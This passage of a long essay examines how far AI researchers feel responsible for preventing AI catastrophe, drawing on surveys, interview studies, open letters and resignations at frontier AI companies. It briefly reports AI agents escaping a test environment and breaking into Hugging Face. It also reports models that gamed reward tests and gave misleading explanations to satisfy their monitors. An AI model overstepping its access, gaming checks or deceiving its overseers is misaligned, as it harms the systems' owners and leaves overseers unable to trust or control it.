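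AI Impacts found in a survey that most researchers do not dismiss catastrophe, which is consistent with the claim that pressure to do enough about it is widespread. But a researcher can give catastrophe a 5 per cent chance without feeling obliged to prevent it.

### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey is badly framed because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and because asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly object that the survey's wording promotes worries about extinction.

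Some of this criticism is unfair. O'Donovan and colleagues say that the survey leaves no room for other ways of framing concern, but its eleven scenarios include biased hiring and loneliness. Grace and colleagues also publish the spread of individual answers and stress how much they vary.

The critics have a stronger case about the numbers. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attributes the 69-year gap to framing. In an experiment by other researchers, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning,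 before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". This made their estimates of the probability of extinction almost a million times lower.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this experiment in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its method. She says she knows of only one such result, and argues that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Her argument reasonably supports the claim that many researchers don't regard the risk as negligible, but it doesn't justify reading much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

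Grace also answers the suspicion that worried people were more willing to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, participants received about $50, and 95 per cent of those who began reached the last page. The best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought a lot about the subject therefore can't have produced that figure.

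This is a good reply, but if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer owes little to expertise. The reply also shows that people can estimate a risk without feeling pressure about it. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about superhuman machines isn't worrying about them, but may still enter 5 per cent.

AI Impacts has its own criticisms of the UCL survey. It says the response rate was 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own survey, and that the UCL team reported no attempt to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. It also calls the selection of invitees opaque and objects to the exclusion of 20 per cent of the completed questionnaires.

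The response rates aren't directly comparable, because AI Impacts' 15 per cent includes everyone who answered anything, while UCL's 4 per cent includes only the responses it analysed. UCL's rate is 7.6 per cent if we count everyone who started, and 5.3 per cent against AI Impacts' 14 if we count only those who finished. AI Impacts still did better, but the response rate in its newest wave fell to 10 per cent, and it excluded 472 of the 2,052 responses, mostly or entirely from people it had invited by mistake. So leaving out a fifth of the questionnaires isn't a fault in itself. The criticism about opacity doesn't apply to the 2026 paper either, which explains how the team built its list. The criticism about measuring bias is fair. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, whereas AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't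 responded and compared them with those who had.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much it can matter who answers a survey. It put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. Ninety-two per cent of the people UCL invited never opened the questionnaire or gave up at once, and nobody knows which way their answers would have shifted the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that expert surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field.

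Neither survey provides much evidence about the frontier AI companies. More than three quarters of UCL's respondents were in universities and research organisations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents frontier companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences it uses to find respondents. The people who signed the July 2026 letter belong to the group these surveys cover least.

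In a 2025 study, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard asked 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI and used a statistical method to sort them into types. The largest type, 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, meaning they saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Another 20.6 per cent of the scientists were positive and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the study, consider it more robust than the AI Impacts survey.

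UCL's 87 per cent doesn't necessarily show complacency. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases but thinks it might also kill everyone could well tell UCL that the benefits balance the risks, and so could one who thinks AI won't change very much. Bao and her colleagues counted these two groups separately and found that only 0.2 per cent of scientists were indifferent.

### Newer surveys

UCL did its fieldwork two years before OpenAI's test models escaped from their lab environment. Tech Brew points out that this was also before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Even AI Impacts' newest survey responses are two years old.

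The news site Cybernews surveyed AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's alarms. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people use it.

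Taken at face value, these results suggest a large change since December 2024, when 34 per cent of AI Impacts' participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The change may be real, but the surveys can't establish it. They asked different questions, and Cybernews had only 103 participants, so its percentages could easily be off by ten points even if the sample were random.

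Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. That is a far higher share than any broad survey has found for a similar danger. But the sample was small and the interviews were about that subject, so the result is weak evidence of how common the worry is.

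Other recent surveys of expert panels define disaster in widely different ways. The median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds of questions to 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That study counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. Neither study's figures are comparable with estimates of the chance of extinction.

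### Who should answer for it

Worried researchers don't necessarily think that they should do anything themselves. Among AI Impacts' survey participants, the median estimate of extinction risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the share who preferred slower progress went from 35 to 34 per cent, though the share who wanted it much slower rose from 5 to 9 per cent. In 2024, 72 per cent also wanted more research on AI safety, but the question was about society's priorities. To test whether fear of regret drives researchers, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they have done about it.

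UCL researchers came closer by asking about responsibility. Two thirds of respondents, about 2,800 people, thought that "the people who create AI systems" should answer for the effects those systems have. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by this and took it as a sign that researchers want to accept responsibility. They may be right, but respondents could have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean themselves, their employer or another company, so a university researcher who agreed may have been thinking of OpenAI.

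In the same survey, nearly a quarter of the greatest worries concerned what users do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists answer for the research and society for the uses. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fuller report on the survey, found that researchers and the public differ on who should be responsible for using AI safely. It also found that researchers want the public involved once there is something to use, but not in earlier choices about what to build. The 272 experts gave the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to organisations, namely the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

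The public doesn't mainly blame individuals. After the reports of escaped test models in 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for such incidents. Some 56 per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 per cent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent the government or regulators, and 7 per cent the company whose systems the AI had entered. Among people over 65, 21 per cent chose the researchers or engineers. Respondents had to pick the party most responsible, so those who chose the company may also blame its engineers. Still, a researcher who feels personally answerable for a catastrophe is holding herself to a stricter standard than most of the public would. Asked how to prevent such incidents, 64 per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage their AI does, compared with 24 per cent who favoured self-regulation and voluntary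 codes of conduct.

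## Interviews on who researchers hold responsible

Two thirds of the researchers in UCL's survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, but the question didn't show whether they included themselves. Interviewers have come closer to clarifying this in studies of about twenty researchers each, usually speaking with each person for about an hour.

### Caring as a matter of taste

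For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and half of the rest were very senior. Four fifths worked in the United States and the others in the EU. Nathan and Hyams found them through colleagues and recommendations, then looked for people to fill gaps in seniority, gender and subject. They asked about the risk of a global catastrophe, how well it is governed and where improvements might come from, and sorted the answers into four themes. They submitted the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

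The most striking theme was what Nathan and Hyams call the engineering mindset, a curiosity about how things work that crowds out curiosity about rules. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not have to think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist accepted that governance was necessary but saw it as other people's passion. Nathan and Hyams think researchers who talk this way assume that interest in governance is a preference, so a scientist can reasonably do without it. They present this as the common attitude but don't say how many of the fifteen interviewees held it.

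Under the theme of self-government, interviewees described researchers and companies regulating themselves, mostly because nobody else regulated them. A biologist who had helped set up a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order recalled having to "stare down" people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. Interviewees tended to think another conference like Asilomar was unlikely. One pointed out that academics led Asilomar, whereas companies drive self-regulation in gene synthesis.

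Interviewees also explained their colleagues' behaviour mainly by money and careers, a theme Nathan and Hyams call pure incentives. Several said the best problem-solvers do technical work because it pays best. Nathan and Hyams suspect that explaining behaviour by incentives places responsibility for it outside the scientific community. Their last theme, norms and persuasion, covers what people do for other reasons, such as academic fashion or moral conviction. Even under this theme, a senior biologist who had worked for better governance looked for arrangements that suited everyone, and insisted that he wasn't trying to convince anybody.

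Many of the interviewees had detailed opinions about policy, from screening DNA orders to giving advanced AI legal personhood. They tended to present themselves as concerned exceptions among indifferent colleagues, which Nathan and Hyams call exceptionalism. One researcher complained that computer scientists know somebody will have to build the laws and institutions to control AI but think this is "somebody else's job". The same researcher admitted to being happier just understanding and building things.

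Interviewees also tended to worry about fields next to their own. One researcher who was used to the safety norms of DNA synthesis was amazed to find none in protein design. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern Collingridge misalignment, after the dilemma about controlling technology early or late. Scientists who could still steer a young technology disregard their influence, while scientists in adjacent fields worry about the technology but can't steer it. There were exceptions, such as an artificial life researcher who worried directly about AI with goals that conflict with ours. But if the pattern is common, many researchers in a field could be worried while few of those who could make a difference are.

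Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for exceptionalism, without choosing between them. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, so each wrongly believes the others are indifferent. Or the others may really be indifferent, and the study interviewed the minority willing to take a view. An anonymous survey of a random sample of researchers could test this by measuring how much they care about catastrophic risk and how much they think their colleagues care. If people report far more concern than they attribute to colleagues, the indifference is largely a misunderstanding. If the two figures match and both are low, the interviewees were unusual. Because people overstate their own virtues, the survey should also cover what they have done, such as whether they have ever raised a concern with a manager. AI Impacts found that many researchers take catastrophe seriously,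 which makes complete indifference unlikely, but it asked them about the risk, not about their colleagues.

### Where the responsibility goes

*Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) is based on interviews with 21 people in Australia who build AI products. They had many others they could hold responsible. Seven worked in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in companies, on products that ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average, and Orr and Davis left the word "ethics" undefined so that people would use it in their own way.

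All 21 practitioners considered ethics critical to their work, and they knew of well-known failures such as racial bias in software used for parole decisions. But they thought others had set the conditions they worked under. Legislators decided what was allowed, and one practitioner described breaking the law as the real worry and ethics as something nice to think about. Employers supplied values, although one person who praised a "highly, highly ethical company" couldn't recall what its motto stood for. Clients decided what the system was for. Once it was handed over, users decided how to use it, and one practitioner compared himself to someone making guns for the army. Some practitioners also held the machine partly responsible, since a system that learns may do things nobody planned.

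The interviewees accepted some responsibility themselves, because clients rarely understood the technology and somebody had to make the technical choices. This responsibility is narrow, and it comes from knowing how the system works, not from having decided that it should exist. Much of what they said about other people's responsibility is true, since an engineer can't write the law or choose the client. Together, though, their answers illustrate the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is split among so many people that it would be hard to find one who felt bound to stop a dangerous project.

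In basic research the share was smaller still. In 2023 a philosopher and two sociologists published a study of their own colleagues at a German research cluster on the principles of intelligence. They held seven focus groups on Zoom, each about 90 minutes long, with a total of 21 people from eight projects. Participants struggled to say what their work might do to society. When asked for the best outcome, they described a better model or a smoother experiment. When asked about her own role in steering AI towards good uses, one professor answered "none, absolutely none".

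Their reasons depended on when they were asked to take responsibility. At the start of a project, they said, nobody can know what will come of it, and after publication, companies and governments can do what they like with the results. This uses the Collingridge dilemma as an excuse, because on this account the researcher is never responsible. Another professor thought harmful uses were unavoidable because even if 99 scientists out of a hundred refrain from something, the one who goes ahead is enough. This reverses the volunteer's dilemma, since one person who acts can undo everyone else's restraint, which makes holding back seem pointless.

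The participants did accept duties over their own conduct, such as running experiments properly and publishing openly. In the study's terms, they accepted obligations in advance but not blame afterwards. That distinction is reasonable for someone who studies eye movements, but much less so for someone training a frontier model, who has a good idea of what the company will do with it. One professor was still uneasy. Speaking of facial recognition and state surveillance, he called researchers "contributors and victims and witnesses" of the whole development, and compared doing one's bit to becoming a vegetarian.

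In these focus groups, doctoral students spoke in front of their supervisors, and the interviewers were colleagues who would report the results to the organisation. Some participants may therefore have kept quiet about worries that would have sounded like criticism of the project, while others may have voiced more concern than they felt.

Some scientists joke about responsibility instead of arguing about it. In *Mind the Gap*, Smith-Doerr and Vardi (2015) observed how three groups of chemists in university and industrial laboratories dealt with ethics policies from day to day. They use the term purposive decoupling for scientists distancing themselves from ethics rules and training, often with humour. A chemist might, for example, complete a compulsory course while making fun of it with the rest of the laboratory. In Meyer and Rowan's account managers do the decoupling, but here the scientists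 do it themselves, even if the managers are sincere. Joking could also produce the misunderstanding in Nathan and Hyams's first reading, since someone who hears colleagues laugh at ethics training will probably conclude that they don't care and keep her own worries to herself.

### People who take it on

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on interviews from 2021 and 2023 in which participants disagreed about who is responsible for AI. One described AI as bits piled on bits, with responsibility spread thinly among them. A developer called Divya first agreed that no specific group was responsible, then said only developers who know the data could remove its bias. Another developer, Manish, said in 2023 that developers can't shift responsibility onto the data. A participant who had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation had seen the refusal to assign responsibility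 hinder progress.

People who accept this responsibility can find it exhausting. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of professionals' experience with AI bias, several described what the study calls ethical fatigue, the strain of arguing for fairness in organisations that reward speed and performance. One said that people care about ethics but "it always takes a back seat to delivery". The study traces the strain to a conflict between people's own standards and their employers' incentives, which leaves individuals to make the moral effort that the organisation doesn't. This is close to the nagging sense of not having done enough in the common account, but these people were worried about biased systems, so the feeling doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe.

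Specialists in AI safety, the study of how to stop advanced AI from causing disaster, talk about responsibility quite differently from the German focus groups, whose members found it difficult to imagine any effect on society. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 of these specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if the AI safety community had not prevented it, and to say what the community had done. Eight talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation and six about spreading a concern for safety among AI developers.

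The specialists also blamed their own movement. Concern about safety had played a part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that these companies existed, because they may have brought dangerous AI closer and started a race. Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave thought the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Someone who hears this can't meet the demand to do enough just by doing more, because some of what people worried about AI did earlier may have increased the danger.

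The AI safety community also had the engineering mindset. Holly Elmore accused it of persuading itself that the best way to save the world was the work it already enjoyed. Three interviewees thought it had long neglected public opinion and policy. So people with a strong sense of responsibility can still choose the duties they like, and they may choose research over dull or unpleasant jobs.

The interviewer did not ask participants why they had entered the field, and the question about the imaginary world invited them to think of the community as a rescuer. The interviewer also warns that everyone approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The interviews therefore can't show that AI researchers in general feel responsible for preventing catastrophe. They do show that some people start from where the technology could end up and work back to what they themselves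 should be doing, whereas the Australian practitioners reasoned in the opposite direction.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community forms by examining its career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions. They traced its ideas to research on existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, draws on their work to warn that people in such a close network may come to think alike. The career advice matters most for explaining pressure. An organisation that tells talented graduates which job would do the most to prevent disaster attracts people who already feel obliged to help, and gives others a reason to feel the same. Two of Nathan and Hyams's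 interviewees had already described effective altruists as unusually persistent about governance or close to their own concerns.

### Inside the frontier companies

By 2025 concern had spread beyond a separate community of specialists. Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers that August and September, including seven who worked at frontier AI companies, four who had left one and nine in universities. All seven at the companies said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself and that their employers encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. Academics described the reverse, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that people in universities avoided it for fear of losing funding.

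Nathan and Hyams's interviewees set themselves apart from their colleagues, whereas Field and colleagues' participants generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did about the risk. These participants drew the contrast between institutions instead. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, and a company researcher thought academics were less aware of it than many members of the public. The Collingridge misalignment has also weakened, since the researchers with the most influence over frontier AI are now among those who discuss its dangers most openly.

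The company researchers offered two explanations for the divide. Some said that watching AI improve from the inside had made the danger vivid. Others said that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies, so the companies collect people who already expect powerful AI. Concern should spread to the rest of the field as AI advances if experience is the cause, but it may stay within the companies if recruitment is. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a company would help distinguish these explanations. Concern seemed rarer outside Silicon Valley. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) was impossible or years away, and several European participants described similar scepticism.

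The sample probably exaggerates the concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven by searching for papers on topics like recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. But this recruitment method can't easily explain why the academics they found in the same ways were more sceptical than the company researchers.

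Researchers also find it easier to discuss a danger than to refuse to add to it. The journalist Jasmine Sun spent months talking off the record to researchers at frontier AI companies, and described what she heard to Qureshi in a podcast that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, recorded in June 2026. Nearly everyone she spoke to expected many people to lose their jobs within a few years, and some thought AI might kill everyone, yet they kept building it. Their motives included optimism, a belief that the technology was coming anyway, and a wish to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed. A few didn't mind whether people or machines ended up in charge. Sun said "doomer" had become the industry's lowest-status label. She thought this put young people off working on safety, though the endorsement of pioneers such as Hinton gave technical safety research some protection.

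Sun's evidence is looser than an academic study's, because she spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, and nobody can check off-the-record remarks. But her evidence fits with what Field and colleagues found, because a company can welcome talk about self-improving AI while its staff look down on anyone who wants to slow it. The label also gives worried employees one more reason to sign a letter with many others rather than speak up alone in a meeting.

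The five main studies include interviews with 99 people in total, too few to measure how common any attitude is. Still, the evidence points fairly clearly to a pressure felt by a self-selected part of the field. Nearly all the researchers interviewed knew that AI could do harm, but those who saw preventing a catastrophe as their own job had mostly joined a community organised around it. The frontier companies complicate this, since many of their researchers share the fear and some have the power to act on it, but Sun's conversations suggest that plenty of them have found reasons to carry on.

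## Letters, resignations and testimony from inside AI companies

Most people in those studies spoke to interviewers anonymously. Since 2023, a growing number of AI company employees have instead signed letters, resigned publicly or talked on camera, knowing that their employers would hear about it. The letters are themselves ethics initiatives, and many signers have explained why they signed, so the letters are the most direct evidence on whether fear of catastrophe produces such initiatives.

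### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. The one-sentence extinction statement followed in May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the companies building the technology. The statement named a priority but committed them to no action. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in AIwire (2023), called it a "wall of shame" to which people were adding their own names, and wanted attention to go to harms companies were already causing.

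In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, signed a letter asking the companies to be more open and to tolerate criticism. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. Computer Weekly quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers these employees feared weren't yet regulated.

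In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and California later sued the company. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared soon after news of the break-in. Its signatories warned of a real risk that, once AI does the research, progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together, so they wanted the US government to help develop them.

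*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) emphasises that the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down now. The letter doesn't use the words "pause" or "extinction". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this allowed people to sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Signatories' comments on the site support his argument. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but wanted it properly planned in case anyone attempted it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. An anonymous Google employee preferred caution "even if the risk is very low". One would expect people with such different estimates of the danger to sign if regret over failing to act drives researchers, but also if signing is easy and the request is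 mild.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first evening has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that this was about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Even so, most Anthropic employees had not signed by then, though some may not have seen it and many aren't researchers. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, including many at Anthropic and OpenAI.

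The list also includes people whose job is to make models more capable. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Fear of catastrophe has therefore spread well beyond AI safety specialists, at least in these companies.

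### Coxon's resignation and the autumn that followed

One of the July signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, leaving the industry altogether, he wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he didn't call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

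Two of his senior colleagues agreed with him in public the same evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which quotes both, cautions that outsiders cannot check such warnings. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), insiders may use a figure of 10 per cent to mean that they are extremely uncertain.

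A New York Times story that The Irish Times carried that month describes what happened inside the companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to others, "Jacob took the group chat public." Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development. Two people recalled that some staff joked they no longer knew how many open letters they had signed or how many private chats about AI safety they had joined. The joke can't establish how many letters there were, but it is good evidence that worried staff were themselves multiplying initiatives, as the common account suggests. It is little evidence about codes and review boards, which employees seldom set up on their own.

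Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a new group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Its purpose differs from that of most of the letters because it implies that the earlier promises need someone to enforce them.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, though he did not propose to stop training. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that more capable agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. He proposed first placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company,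 then agreeing common standards among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking a global agreement. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

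Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and arrangements for pacing the frontier as a whole.

By October, public resignations were common enough that people who resigned remarked on it. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, began his explanation for leaving by admitting that it had "become something of a cliché" and that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that Robinson isn't particularly worried about existential risk. He objected to more ordinary carelessness, so even a dramatic resignation isn't always a response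 to fear of catastrophe. The audience was tiring of them too. In September, an AI reporter at Fortune (2026) had written of another doomsday post that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 people and has published twelve of the interviews on frominside.ai. All twelve interviewees work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high.

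On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought they could fix the problem, others wanted training to stop, and staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. The models had learned to game the tests that earned them rewards, and the most advanced gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that employees thought executives were "out of touch" with the severity of the risks and feared that they would choose profit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that keeping a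 model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

### Why they spoke and why they stayed

Some people describe a duty to warn. "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct," Irving said. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the July letter because he thought it "would be negligent" to have no plan for slowing down if that became necessary. His reason comes closest to a fear of being guilty of doing too little, since he didn't know whether anyone would ever need the plan. An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that politicians still thought talk of AI's abilities was marketing, while colleagues debated whether AI would be beyond their control in two years or four.

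Few people express guilt openly. Swante Scholz of Google came close when he commented on the letter, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Coxon said his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", which sounds more like accumulated strain than a calculation of risks. Amodei recalled asking himself early in his career the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful builder can reduce it.

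Others think they can do more good from inside. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mishkin urged staff who were thinking of leaving to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In December, Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff have this leverage because companies fear being seen by their own staff as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep talented people. But staff have this leverage only while they might leave, so it depends partly on people like Coxon. Jeffrey Ladish, another of Palisade's interviewees, had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

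Competition is by far the most common reason. About twenty of the first 70 comments on the July letter mention a race or rivalry between companies or countries. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Marks likewise explains that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

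Competition can explain both why people want a government to act and why they keep working. If no company can stop alone, employees aren't to blame when their own company continues. Irving disputes that premise, saying that the companies overstate the coordination problem and could stop unilaterally. If he is right, signatories who ask Washington for tools are too lenient on their own employers. Otherwise, one company's restraint would mostly give its rivals the lead. The July letter doesn't resolve the question, because its signatories assert the competitive pressure without saying what a company would lose by resisting it.

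### How much the testimony can tell us

There is fairly good evidence that Coxon is sincere. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI in the same post. What he wrote in public also matches what staff wrote to one another in private. These are reasons to believe that he means what he says, but they have no bearing on whether AI will kill anybody.

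Critics see these warnings as marketing, because staff who say their company's product could end the world are also telling investors that it is very powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Some critics also suspect that the companies want regulations that would favour the largest firms. Quartz had already described Amodei's January 2026 essay as "a positioning statement", and Alberto records that some readers took the September essay for a ploy ahead of the share sale. The suspicion is more plausible for executives than for employees. Amodei, for example, wanted any slowdown to include stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of his company's rivals. Anonymous signatories get no publicity, and Hubinger's statement that his employer lacks a plan is hard to explain as marketing, though a company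 can profit from warnings even when its staff sincerely believe them.

Self-justification is harder to rule out. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport found the researchers who agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs more shocking than his resignation. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible company. Coxon also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help to justify pushing ahead. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Staff at every company can say the same about the others, so the argument is little help in deciding who is right, though it may be true of one of them. A researcher can show that it is more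 than an excuse by naming in advance what would make her leave. Nanda names a condition, but he also judges whether it holds. His colleague Mary Phuong told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

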